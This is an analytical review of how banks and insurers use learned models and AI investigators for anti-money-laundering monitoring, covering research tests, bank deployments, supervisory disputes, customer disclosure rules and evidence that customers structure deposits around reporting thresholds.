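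The gains came mostly from looking at whom an account deals with. A model that used only each account's own history caught close to 80% of the justified alerts. Counting the account's counterparties and their counterparties added 11.6 percentage points. A second set of features, which added 13.4 points on its own, came from taking 50 random walks from the account along the network of transfers and recording how often and how soon they reached an account already known to be suspicious. Both sets together added 15.5 points, which would bring the share caught to about 95%.

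But the random walks require the bank to know by today which of yesterday's accounts were suspicious, and investigations take much longer. When Eddin and colleagues assumed a delay of seven days and used the model's own guesses in place of the missing findings, the gain from the walks fell to 6.4 points at best. They concluded that a bank in this position may as well drop the walks and count counterparties instead. The labelling may also have increased the gain from the walks somewhat. If a transfer was suspicious, the researchers marked the accounts at both ends as suspicious that day, so suspicious accounts always came in connected pairs.

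A ranking model cannot find a launderer the rules missed. If the rules catch 30% of all laundering and the model keeps 90% of that, the combined system catches 27%.

### A newer test on insurance claims

*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) tested learned models at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. The setting differs from a bank's because the laundering takes place through claims, for example when someone insures a stolen car and reports it damaged. An insurer can also act at once by refusing a payout if it suspects fraud as well as laundering, though suspicion of laundering alone is not enough.

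The data contained 148 claims that Fremtind had both refused and reported for suspected laundering between 2020 and 2025, 1,582 that it had judged fraudulent, 1,800 where it had suspected fraud but lacked enough evidence to go to the police, and about 2.5 million that it had never investigated. The researchers kept one claim per customer so that the model could not do well just by recognising someone from the training data. They describe their 66 features in eight groups, from premium payments to household composition, and so disclose much more than the older studies did.

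Fremtind's staff can review only a small share of claims, somewhere between 2% and 6%. The researchers therefore measured how many of the laundering claims appeared near the top of the ranking and averaged over three cut-offs:

score = 0.25 × recall at 2% + 0.50 × recall at 4% + 0.25 × recall at 6%.

A random ranking would score 4%. Gradient-boosted trees scored 53% when trained only on the laundering claims and 65% when trained on all the investigated claims, including fraud. Training on more examples of loosely related wrongdoing therefore helped more than limiting training to the very small set of laundering claims. A model trained to distinguish the different kinds of wrongdoing scored only 58%.

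Even so, most of the claims near the top were not laundering. The best model's average precision was 2.3%, which means roughly that, on average, about 98% of the claims ranked above a laundering claim were not laundering. The model also beat Fremtind's existing rules, but the insurer does not disclose by how much, so it is hard to tell from the test what a company would gain by switching.

### Comparing rules and a model at the same number of alerts

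Artificial data allow a fuller comparison, because whoever generated the data knows which transactions are laundering. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, published in August 2026, uses about 9.5 million artificial transactions that include 17 laundering patterns. The researchers trained on the earliest 6.65 million transactions, tuned on the next 1.43 million and tested on the last 1.43 million, which contained 1,697 cases of laundering.

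The rules raised 152,464 alerts and caught 525 of the 1,697 cases. Their precision (the share of alerts that were correct) was 0.34%, and their recall (the share of cases caught) was 31%. The learned model, again gradient-boosted trees, raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. Its precision was 89%, but it missed 1,633 cases, so its recall was 3.8%.

Readers could use these figures to argue for either system. The model's alerts were about 260 times as likely to be right, while the rules caught eight times as much laundering. But the comparison is uneven because the researchers had set the model's threshold to aim for 90% precision, whereas the rules flagged more than one transaction in ten. Any system looks precise if it flags only near-certain cases. In the same test, a simple logistic regression reached 100% precision by raising only about six alerts.

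A fair comparison gives both systems the same number of alerts and asks which catches more, or fixes the catch and asks which needs fewer alerts, as Jullum and colleagues did. The researchers didn't run the rules and the model at exactly the same number, but they also report the model's recall when analysts work through its top 1%, 3% and 5% of transactions. The number of cases in each follows from that:

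| System | Alerts | Laundering caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 152,464 | 525 | 0.34% | 30.9% |
| Model, strict threshold | 72 | 64 | 89% | 3.8% |
| Model, top 1% | about 14,260 | about 236 | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| Model, top 3% | about 42,770 | about 429 | 1.0% | 25.3% |
| Model, top 5% | about 71,280 | about 580 | 0.8% | 34.2% |

The model catches more cases than the rules with fewer than half as many alerts. Linear interpolation between the 3% and 5% results suggests it would need roughly 60,000 alerts to match the rules' 525 cases, about 60% fewer than the rules produced. The paper states that the model cuts investigators' workload by about three orders of magnitude, but this compares 72 alerts with the rules' 152,464 and ignores that the 72 alerts find an eighth as many cases.

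For a hypothetical service with 5 million transactions a day, the researchers estimate that the strict version of the model would need about 14 analysts, each working six hours a day and spending 20 minutes per alert. On the same assumptions, using the model to catch as much laundering as the rules do would take nearly 12,000 analysts. The smaller team would work efficiently but miss 96% of the laundering.

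The rules in this test were also a weak baseline. They flagged unusually large transactions, plus any cross-border transaction between banks in different places. Choosing the same number of transactions at random would have caught about 181 cases, so the rules did only about three times better than chance. A bank that has spent years adjusting dozens of rules should do better, so the model's advantage over it would probably be smaller.

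The researchers also tried methods that use no labels. At around one alert per 10,000 transactions, an isolation forest, which looks for transactions that a few random splits separate from the rest, raised about 128 alerts, of which one was correct. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary transactions and flags those it reproduces badly, was correct in about 43 of its 161 alerts. The model trained on labels did much better, with 64 of 72 correct, which fits what Lorenz and colleagues found for bitcoin. However, artificial data favour the labelled approach because every label is present and correct.

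The researchers conclude that the strict version reliably catches laundering above 50,000 currency units, but their numbers don't support this. It missed 51 cases above that amount, so even if all 64 cases it caught were also that large, it would have found only 56% of the total.

### What the labels record

In real data, the label is an officer's decision to report, which can be far from proof of laundering. Goldar and colleagues searched public court records and found that none of the reported cases in their data had led to a prosecution for laundering. The authorities may have lacked time or evidence, so this doesn't mean the customers were innocent, but nobody had confirmed that they were guilty.

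The quality of the evidence also varied from case to case. In one, technicians found that a sports car's electronic identifier matched that of a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a customer claimed about $90,000 for items allegedly stolen in a burglary. The customer's known income could not explain the purchases, and the investigator chose not to ask for bank statements that might have settled the matter. Both cases have the same label, so a model learns equally from each.

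Officers' judgement may not be a high standard to copy. Goldar and colleagues cite work by Ogbeide and others in which experienced anti-money-laundering professionals did no better than novices when researchers compared their risk assessments with court outcomes. They also cite a review by the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, which found institutions filing reports mainly to show compliance. A model trained on such a bank's records will learn to recognise the cases that worried its officers. It could score well in a test while producing more of the reports that the authorities already ignore.

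Labels can also depend on how busy investigators were. At Fremtind, the number of investigations rose and fell over time, perhaps because of staffing or pressure from regulators. If investigators were busiest in a year when many customers bought a certain product, a model could learn to treat that product as suspicious. Goldar and colleagues reduced this risk by removing some ordinary claims from the periods with few investigations, so that a claim's date did little to predict its label.

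The old rules also determine which cases get labels. Officers mostly judge cases that a rule has flagged, so the bank has many verdicts on cash deposits just under $10,000 and hardly any on schemes that no rule covers. Jullum and colleagues partly filled the gap by counting unflagged transactions as legal, which is correct for nearly all of them. If one in 1,000 were laundering, about 16 of their 16,192 unflagged transactions would have the wrong label, compared with 750 reported transactions. Those 16 would be the kind of laundering that the rules miss, so the model would learn to miss it too.

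The same 16 would distort the test. If a model flagged one of them, the researchers would count it as a false positive, so a model that found a new kind of laundering would score worse than one that copied the rules. The old rules also influence the model through its features. Jullum and colleagues included earlier alerts among them, so a customer may look riskier only because the rules once flagged that customer.

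### When a model trained on alerts can raise new ones

A bank would like to use its old alerts to find launderers among customers whom no rule has flagged. Jensen and Iosifidis set out when this is legitimate. They keep x for a customer's features and y = 1 for a customer the bank should report, and add s, which is 1 if the existing system has flagged the customer. A model trained on alerts estimates the probability of y = 1 among flagged customers, and the bank needs it for all customers. The bank can use the one for the other if

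P(y = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x, s = 1).

This holds if s and y are independent given x, meaning that among customers with identical features, those the system flagged are no more likely to deserve a report than those it did not flag.

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 customers with identical values for every input the model uses. The bank's rules also use newspaper reports about crime, which are not among the model's inputs, and flag 100 of these customers because of them. Officers find that 20 of the 100 deserve a report. Among the other 900, only 9 do. The model learns from the alerts that customers like these have a 20% risk, but the true risk is 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%. If the bank used the model on all 1,000 customers, the model would overestimate their risk about sevenfold.

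The bank also needs every kind of customer who might deserve a report to have some chance of being flagged. Formally, P(s = 1 | x) must be above zero wherever P(y = 1 | x) is above zero. If the rules never flag people who deposit less than $5,000, the bank has no verdicts on them. The model will still score them, but only by extrapolating from customers who behaved differently.

Fixed rules make it hard to meet both conditions at once. If the model's inputs x include everything the rules use, customers with the same x are either all flagged or all unflagged, so independence holds automatically. But the bank then has verdicts on every risky kind of customer only if its rules already flag every risky kind, and in that case it doesn't need a model to find new ones. If x leaves out something the rules use, one customer can be flagged while another with the same x is not, as in the newspaper example.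 Independence then requires the omitted information to have no bearing on laundering, although the people who wrote the rules presumably used it because they thought it did.

Banks can avoid this problem by investigating some customers whom the rules did not pick. A random sample would satisfy both conditions, because selection would not depend on guilt and every customer would have some chance of being selected. It would also be expensive, because so few customers deserve a report. Deng and colleagues tested a cheaper method on their 92 accounts, choosing each account to investigate by how much its verdict would improve the model. This did significantly better than picking accounts at random. A bank that used this method would get more from each review, but it would again be using a model to choose whom to investigate.

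None of this undermines Eddin and colleagues' ranking of alerts, because they applied their model only to the kind of case it was trained on.

### AI models as investigators

A bank can now give a general-purpose AI model the file on an alert and ask it to investigate the case as an officer would. In May 2026, O'Donoghue (2026) reported in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* on a test by Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models. The firm gave models from four leading providers 110 fraud scenarios written by experts, and even the best models got about a third of the risk ratings wrong.

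Bretton AI released a harder test, L1 AML Bench, in December 2026. "L1" refers to the first line of review, where an analyst makes the initial decision about an alert. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that 14 models worked on 79 cases, and that a model passed a case only if it made the right decision about escalation and left an accurate record that the bank could defend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate (43%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%).

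The pass rate doesn't measure recall, although Randall concludes from it that AI "catches less than half". The models agreed with human analysts' decisions in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. So more than half of the attempts that reached the right decision failed that standard. A bank might tolerate this if an officer rewrites the file, but the officer would have to check the evidence again, which is most of the work.

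For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than from misreading the data. In these cases, the model identified the warning signs but still drew the wrong conclusion. The models did much worse on complicated cases, with an average pass rate of 13% when ten or more counterparties were involved. Eight of the models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless cases. Missing a necessary escalation is usually the more dangerous mistake for a bank.

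Bretton AI sells AI services to banks, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the task, although it would hardly gain from making every model look worse than it is. The more serious doubt is about the benchmark's answer key, which consists of human analysts' verdicts, the same kind of label that Goldar and colleagues warn about. Every model failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. Some of those are probably just difficult, but in others the analysts' verdicts may be debatable. A second team of analysts reviewing the same files would show how many.

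## What working bank systems and their supervisors show

In a working bank, staff close cases because of a model's score, regulators ask why, and some customers lose their accounts. Research tests on old alerts have no such consequences. Few researchers have studied models in use at banks, partly because banks worry that criminals would learn from whatever they disclose. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the banks themselves and their suppliers.

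### HSBC's results with Google's system

Unlike most banks, HSBC has published figures from live use. It developed a learned model with Google called Dynamic Risk Assessment. According to *HSBC*, a report by Celent, a research firm that gave the bank an award, HSBC made the model its primary monitoring system. The model went live in Britain in the second half of 2021 and in Mexico and Singapore a year later.

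HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* claims that the bank now finds two to four times more financial crime than before, with 60% fewer false positive cases. In a post for Google Cloud, HSBC gives the same range but writes that the number of alerts fell by 60%, which is a different quantity. Suppose the old system raised 1,000 alerts, of which 50 were justified. The new system's results could then be any of these:

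| What fell by 60% | Growth in justified alerts | Justified | Unjustified | False positive share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | Double | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| All alerts | Fourfold | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| False positives | Double | 100 | 380 | 79% |
| False positives | Fourfold | 200 | 380 | 66% |

Investigators would find a good case in one in two alerts or roughly one in five, depending on the interpretation. Either would be a big improvement on one in 20.

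HSBC measured both figures by comparing the new system with its previous one. Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, marks them "As measured by HSBC". Both companies have reason to want good results, since Google sells the product and HSBC helped to build it. The comparison would be most convincing if HSBC had run both systems on the same customers in the same months, without letting investigators know which system had raised each alert.

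At a 2025 conference, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, Nish Ranatunga, said the bank was finding more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as under the old rules, and four times faster (O'Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*). He was counting reports that HSBC's own staff chose to file, not confirmed laundering. Reports could also rise for reasons other than a better model, and Ranatunga himself did not give machine learning all the credit. For example, if staff have 400 alerts to read instead of 1,000, they can spend two and a half times as long on each and may notice things they would have missed.

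The gain in speed is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what is suspicious. Celent reports that checking 24 months of past activity in Britain used to take about a month and now takes a few days. This helps when a bank learns of a new laundering pattern and wants to know whether any customers have already used it.

### Why many banks keep their rules

Other banks have been more cautious. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, Gerlings and Constantiou (2022) describe a European bank that kept its rules and added a model to sort the alerts. They did action research there for two years, working with the bank on the change they were studying, and conducted 23 interviews with its staff.

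The bank ran its transactions through 70 to 100 fixed rules. A random forest, which combines the verdicts of many decision trees that each learned from a different random part of the data, then gave a score from 1 to 100 to alerts from some of the simpler rules. The bank tried two ways of using the score:

- The model closed the lowest-scoring alerts by itself, and the investigators never saw them. This cut their workload by about 20%.
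- The model closed nothing. Investigators and the planners who hand out their work could see the score, and the planners put the riskiest alerts first.

A 20% cut is far less than the 80% fall in false positives that Eddin and colleagues achieved on past alerts. The figures measure slightly different things, but a working bank also has good reasons to save less. This one let the model judge alerts from only some of its rules, and closed only those within the level of risk that managers had agreed to accept. A dedicated team also checked the closed alerts, which used up some of the time saved. Those checks are probably worth the time, because without them the bank would not find out which alerts the model had wrongly closed, and would have no human verdicts on low-scoring cases for training the next version.

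According to Gerlings and Constantiou, the bank kept its essential rules to stay within its risk appetite and to disturb investigators' work as little as possible. Ranking also suits the records a bank has. If the model fails, the bank can switch it off and still have its earlier monitoring, because it kept its rules.

A ranking model can't find launderers whom the rules miss, so some banks run several models side by side. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed staff at a Dutch bank that uses one model to filter the rules' alerts, a second to score customers and a third, trained without labels, to look for unusual behaviour. The staff said this produced fewer false positives and missed fewer cases than rules alone. They could see that the bank was reporting more suspicious transactions but, like HSBC, they could not measure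 recall.

### Which explanations each party needs

Investigators at the European bank wrote a comment giving the outcome when they closed an alert, but the model left only a score. This caused no day-to-day trouble, but auditors sometimes ask why the bank closed a particular alert, and investigators working on a larger case may need to reopen old ones. A data scientist at the bank doubted that anyone could fully explain why the model closed some alerts and left others open.

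Showing investigators the score created a different problem. One said that the priority level "influences me quite a bit". Gerlings and Constantiou warn that investigators may put much less effort into alerts with low scores than into those with high ones. This could also spoil the training data for later models. If an investigator dismisses a launderer's case after a quick look because the model gave it a low score, the dismissal is recorded as a human verdict, and the next model learns the same mistake.

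Interviews can't show how often a score changes a decision, but a bank could find out by hiding the score on a random selection of alerts and checking whether investigators report a different share of them than when the score is visible. Removing the score from everyone's screen would be unpopular. One planner said "Don't take it away", although another said they didn't know what the scores meant.

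The two interview studies suggest that people in different jobs need quite different explanations:

| Who | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Investigator | Which behaviour made this customer stand out, in the terms investigators normally use |
| Planner | What the score means, and how many alerts the model closes for each rule |
| Developer or model validator | Error rates, changes in the incoming data and the influence of each feature |
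| Auditor or supervisor | Why the bank closed a particular alert, how it built and tested the system, and who is accountable |

One of the Dutch banks gave its investigators the output of SHAP, a technique that divides a model's score among the features that produced it. If the average alert scores 0.2 and the café owner's scores 0.7, SHAP might attribute 0.35 of the difference to her cash deposits and 0.15 to how quickly money leaves her account. The investigator then knows where to look first, but still has to find out whether the cash came from the café's sales.

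Kuiper and colleagues also asked what supervisors need. They held 13 interviews with 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One of the four researchers worked at De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and a bank supervisor. The researchers listed ten kinds of information that could support an explanation, such as the training data, the system's accuracy and the people accountable for it.

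For money laundering, the supervisors considered all ten relevant. One bank considered only four relevant to supervisors, and it left out the reasons for a particular outcome, which an auditor would probably ask about first. Another bank accepted nine and part of the tenth. Kuiper and colleagues conclude that banks and supervisors disagree about how much needs explaining, but on money laundering the disagreement is mostly between one bank and the other participants.

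The anti-money-laundering supervisor told Kuiper and colleagues that it did not prescribe any type of model. A bank could use any system it could explain to its own staff and to the supervisor, who would decide case by case whether the explanation was good enough. The rules for credit risk are stricter, requiring a bank to run a new model alongside the old one for at least three years before it can get approval. But deciding case by case leaves banks unsure which systems will be accepted. Kuiper and colleagues describe a possible stalemate in which banks wait to hear what supervisors will allow, while supervisors wait to see a working system before answering.

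### The dispute between bunq and the Dutch central bank

Dutch law requires a bank to establish what a customer wants an account for before opening it. *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes how the online bank bunq used data analysis and artificial intelligence to build a "regular user profile". Bunq assumed that the vast majority of retail customers would fit this profile, instead of asking each one why they wanted an account. It then monitored their transactions, questioned anyone who stopped fitting the profile and changed the profile if necessary.

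DNB objected and in 2019 ordered bunq to change its methods. It argued that bunq wrongly started monitoring accounts before learning their purpose. It also argued that if all retail customers had the same profile, bunq could not tell what was unusual for any one of them. The second objection seems more serious, because a bank that makes the same assumptions about a café owner and a teacher has to work out afterwards how they differ.

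The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal decided the case on 18 October 2022. It held that the law does not prescribe how a bank must investigate its customers, and that a reasoned assumption is enough if it lets the bank assess the risk a customer poses. The tribunal also rejected DNB's complaint about monitoring, because that complaint relied on the claim that bunq's profiles were inadequate, and the tribunal had accepted the profiles. The ruling established that bunq's approach was lawful in these respects, but it is not evidence that the approach caught more launderers than asking questions would have.

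The tribunal ruled against bunq on some points. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) points out that the tribunal upheld findings that bunq had failed to investigate where customers' money came from, to establish who ultimately owned corporate customers, and to follow the stricter rules for politically exposed persons, whose prominent public positions carry a higher risk of corruption. The same day, bunq (2022) told its users that it had won a "historic court case" on the use of modern technology. Both accounts accurately describe parts of the ruling.

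DNB later fined bunq €2.6 million for failures in how it handled alerts between January 2021 and May 2022. In four files on high-risk customers, bunq had not followed up sufficiently on warning signs, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). It also could not show why it had reported some transactions and not others with similar characteristics. A spokesperson replied that bunq uses "the most advanced technology" and keeps strengthening its systems, according to Silicon Canals' *DNB fines bunq €2.6M*. DNB imposed the fine in May 2025 and rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed the next month.

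Together, the ruling and the fine leave Dutch banks fairly free to choose how they raise alerts, but much less free in how they handle them. A better model would not have helped with the four files, because the alerts already existed.

### FinCEN's proposal to judge programmes by their effectiveness

American regulators are trying to change what they examine. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), published in April, proposes to "fundamentally reform" what banks and ten other kinds of financial business must do. The stated aim is for their programmes to produce better outcomes for institutions, law enforcement and national security agencies. The proposal would also give FinCEN a larger role in supervision, in coordination with the banking regulators. It replaces a 2024 proposal, which FinCEN does not intend to finalise.

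The reform goes back to a law Congress passed in January 2021. Legislators complained then that the reporting system was designed around "aging, decades-old technology" rather than the more sophisticated systems that most institutions now run.

The rule is not final. The law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), still described it as a proposal on 26 October. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other agencies in April, proposed a matching rule in July. Under it, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and pay less attention to "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

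The proposed American standard could make learned models more attractive. A bank that replaces a well-documented rule with a model takes a risk even if the model works better, because an examiner may find a case that the rule would have flagged and the model missed. The bank would face less risk if examiners treated a few such cases as isolated. In the Netherlands, DNB based its fine on four files. Under the proposed standard, an American supervisor would probably have to argue that those four files revealed a wider failure.

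It is hard to tell whether a programme is effective. In 2020, FinCEN asked for comments on defining an effective programme as one that, among other things, gives the authorities information "with a high degree of usefulness". But a bank usually can't tell how useful its reports were. If examiners judged banks by the number of reports instead, banks could satisfy them by reporting more people on weaker grounds.

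### What banks may tell the customers they flag

The explanations that banks prepare for investigators and auditors are not meant for customers. Kuiper and colleagues found that the Dutch banks used their AI systems with only internal users in mind. US law also prohibits disclosing a suspicious activity report, or any information that would reveal that one exists, to the person it concerns.

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators on 2 September, gives the reasons for the ban on disclosing these reports. Disclosure could damage an investigation by warning suspects, discourage banks from filing reports, and endanger the people who file them.

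The ban covers the report but not the facts and transactions behind it, which makes it narrower than many banks seem to have assumed. If the café owner's bank becomes suspicious, it can ask her where the cash comes from, name the dates and amounts that worry it, and tell her that it is closing her account because of suspected suspicious activity. She could then bring in her till records. The bank must not tell her that it has filed a report. She may well guess, but the agencies state that sharing the underlying facts doesn't count as disclosing a report just because a sensible person could infer that one exists.

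Banks tend to say little when they act on an account. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a commentary by lawyers, calls their communications "typically minimalist". The September statement may not change this much, because it does not require banks to give any particular explanation, as Sidley, another law firm, notes. Saying too much may break the law, while saying too little normally only upsets a departing customer. Also, if a bank explained every closure except those where it had filed a report, customers could read its silence as a sign of a report.

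Most wrongly flagged customers suffer little or no harm. Either an officer dismisses the alert and the customer never hears about it, or the customer gets an awkward phone call. HSBC admits that its old system led it to call customers unnecessarily about "completely legitimate activity". The harm is serious when a bank delays payments or closes an account without explaining why, because the customer can't correct a mistake they don't know about.

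Official documents show that losing access to banking is a real problem, but not how often false alerts cause it. The US agencies issued their statement after commenters on payment fraud asked how banks could communicate openly with customers during investigations that may end in an account closure. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, during its 2021–22 session, the government accepted that people need a bank account to take part in society. It explained that banks may generally choose their customers, but that their special duty of care limits this freedom and courts can review individual cases, and it cited two Dutch rulings from 2021 as examples. In the next session, a minister told the Tweede Kamer of plans to bring banks together with the customer groups that were struggling to access payment services.

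The authorities' best reply to the complaint that flagged customers have no remedy is that they can go to court. But court is slow and expensive for somebody who has no account to receive wages, and a customer who doesn't know the bank's reasons will find it hard to prepare a case. Telling customers the facts is cheaper for everyone, but a launderer who hears that nine deposits of $9,500 caused concern learns something about what the bank looks for.

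Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, argue that learned models make the problem worse. A rule ties suspicion to an identifiable event, such as a large deposit, which the customer can dispute. A model may flag a pattern spread over many transactions and several countries, where no single transaction would explain the result. Their argument is conceptual, and the Dutch interviews offer some evidence against it. Staff at the bank with three models said that the models gave analysts more information about why a case was suspicious than the rules had. The bank could also use that information to give customers a better explanation, within the limits of the law.

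### Why banks seldom learn whether a report was useful

Gerlings and Constantiou write that banks rarely learn the outcome of their reports, and that government investigators can take months to reach a conclusion. They cite earlier research suggesting that about 5% of alert investigations lead to a report and about 10% of reports lead to an investigation by law enforcement. At those rates, 1,000 alert investigations would lead to about 50 reports and 5 law enforcement investigations.

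Banks therefore have no outside check on the officers' decisions they use to tune rules and train models. If officers wrongly believe that a harmless habit is a sign of laundering, a rule that targets it will seem to work, and a model will learn to flag it.

The same gap makes the HSBC result difficult to interpret. Suppose a bank doubles its reports from 50 to 100. If the number that help an investigation rises from 5 to 10, the new system produces twice as many useful reports. If it stays at 5, the authorities have 50 more reports to read for no benefit. The bank can't tell from its own records which of these has happened.

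Gerlings and Constantiou mention a reason to be less troubled by this. International standards require banks to report suspicious transactions, not to find out who is guilty, so an officer's judgement that something is suspicious may be the right thing for a model to predict. That is a fair defence of a model meant to help the bank comply with the law, but it doesn't show whether monitoring reduces crime.

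Banks do get some other kinds of feedback. Supervisors tell them when they have handled files badly, as DNB told bunq, and FinCEN publishes findings from many institutions' reports. In September 2026, for example, it released an analysis of digital asset investment scams that covered 33,904 reports and about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, according to Morrison Foerster. A bank can use such an analysis to write a new rule, but not to work out which of its own reports were worth sending.

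The legislators behind the 2021 law wanted more than this, and called for "more routine and systemic" communication and feedback among banks, regulators and law enforcement. Because nearly 13,000 reports are filed a day, the authorities would struggle to respond to all of them, but they could judge whether a random 1% were useful. They would need to assess about 130 reports a day, and a bank that files 10,000 a year would get about 100 verdicts back, enough to tell whether the share of its reports that proved useful was closer to 5% or to 20%. The authorities would have to wait until investigators had had time to use the reports, and they could withhold verdicts that might compromise an active case.

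## Evidence that customers adapt to reporting thresholds

Banks keep most of their own thresholds secret, but the $10,000 threshold above which US banks must report cash is public. Customers have split deposits to stay under it for about forty years, which provides a long record of how people respond when they know what a monitoring system flags.

### How splitting deposits became a crime

According to *Searching for Smurfs*, structuring had become a problem by the mid-1980s, and Congress outlawed it in 1986. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the customer knew structuring was illegal. Congress responded by deleting the word "willfully" from the statute.

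The government now has to show only that someone split transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000 and meant to avoid the report. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, points out that the money can be legal. For example, a shopkeeper who splits honest takings because she dislikes government paperwork is committing a crime.

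Banks total each customer's cash for the day, so splitting a sum within one day often fails to avoid a cash report. A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday avoids the report, but FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* counts this as structuring too, and banks should report it as suspicious if the amounts are large enough. Banks therefore have to look for patterns across days and branches, much as an AI provider has to look across requests if a user spreads a harmful task over several of them. Banks generally set their own confidential thresholds below $10,000 and add rules for running totals over several days, like the FFIEC's 15-day example.

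Under such rules, depositing just less than the threshold can attract more attention than exceeding it. AUSTRAC's *Offender structures $2.5 million over five years to evade tax* describes an Australian retailer who made 28 cash deposits of A$9,500 into his credit card account, often two on the same day. Deposits above the threshold would have produced routine reports, but these led his bank to report him as suspicious. Police found that he had structured more than A$2.5 million over five years.

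### Clustering below public and secret thresholds

If many people avoid a threshold, there should be unusually many transactions just below it and unusually few just above. Economists first used this idea to study taxpayers who report incomes slightly under the start of a higher tax bracket. They fit a smooth curve to the amounts further from the threshold, use the curve to estimate how many transactions would fall near the threshold if nobody avoided it, and count the surplus just below it.

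Nershi (2020), in *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?*, applied the method to cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers swap bitcoin or ether for ordinary money. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force told exchanges to verify the identity of anyone trading 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Unlike banks, many exchanges publish the size of every trade. Her final sample covered 23 exchanges in eight countries, and her estimates use 34 days of trades from summer 2020. She measured the surplus of trades in the 100 dollars or euros below the threshold, then did the same at 700 and 1,300, where no rule applied.

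| Trades | Surplus below 700 | Surplus below 1,000 | Surplus below 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin to dollars | −1.0 | 5.8 | −0.1 |
| Bitcoin to euros | −0.3 | 5.3 | −0.5 |
| Bitcoin to yen | 5.8 | 18.1 | 12.3 |
| Ether to dollars | −0.4 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Ether to euros | −0.6 | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Ether to yen | −1.0 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

For dollars and euros, the surplus appears only at the real threshold. The yen results are less conclusive because the estimates at 1,300 are also large, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

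The size of the effect is less clear. Nershi interprets 5.8 as nearly six times as many trades as predicted. That can't be right, because her comparison estimate for the British Virgin Islands is −3.2, which would then imply a negative number of trades. Researchers using her procedure normally express the surplus as a multiple of the average number of trades in one step of the histogram. Her steps are 10 dollars wide, so the 100-dollar range contains ten. If she used that unit, 5.8 means about 58% more trades than predicted, which is still a large surplus.

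Her best evidence that people were avoiding the check, and not just choosing convenient amounts, comes from the British exchange Extstock, which applied the threshold in euros whatever currency the customer used. Trades from ether into euros clustered just below €1,000, while trades into dollars clustered around $1,115, which was just below €1,000 at the average exchange rate. Hardly anyone would choose $1,115 for convenience. Trades from ether into bitcoin, which required no identity check, showed no such cluster.

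The bitcoin estimates also varied by country, from no significant surplus in the United States to 5.4 in Britain and 16.6 in Japan. Nershi's explanation is that exchanges enforce the check at 1,000, which a regulator can easily verify, but neglect the vaguer duty to look for risky customers below that threshold.

A study of secret thresholds, *Searching for Smurfs*, had a different result. It tested whether customers of the Danish bank Spar Nord knew its alert thresholds, using about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another from 2019. The researchers looked for a surplus of transactions below each threshold together with a shortage above it, and found no sign that either type of customer had adapted.

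The test always detected structuring in simulated data when 0.5% of the transactions were altered. When 0.1% were altered, most versions of the test detected it in the larger data set, but none did in the smaller one, where the simulated launderers had replaced 49 large transactions with 106 smaller ones. Launderers operating on that scale could have known the bank's threshold without the test detecting them.

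Spar Nord later abolished one of the thresholds, so the researchers compared transactions from the month before the change with those from the same period a year later. The distributions did not differ significantly. This second test is weaker than it looks, because launderers who had learned the old threshold might have carried on as before without knowing it was gone.

The two studies give some evidence that secrecy works, since people clustered below the public threshold and not below the secret ones. But the comparison is limited because Nershi studied cryptocurrency traders avoiding an identity check, while the Danish researchers studied bank customers who might not have wanted to avoid anything. Launderers who don't know the exact threshold can also stay far below it, which leaves no cluster to find.

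### Who the US government caught

Nershi argues that most people wouldn't bother to avoid an identity check unless they had something to hide, although she accepts that some may simply value privacy. American seizure records cast doubt on her argument.

TIGTA examined cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had seized money mainly because of structuring. They had used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner. From 431 investigations, TIGTA drew a random sample of 306 and dropped five that did not belong in the review:

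| Source of the money | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Legal, with no other offence established | 231 |
| Legal, but with tax violations | 21 |
| Illegal, or linked to other illegal activity | 26 |
| Impossible to determine | 23 |
| Total | 301 |

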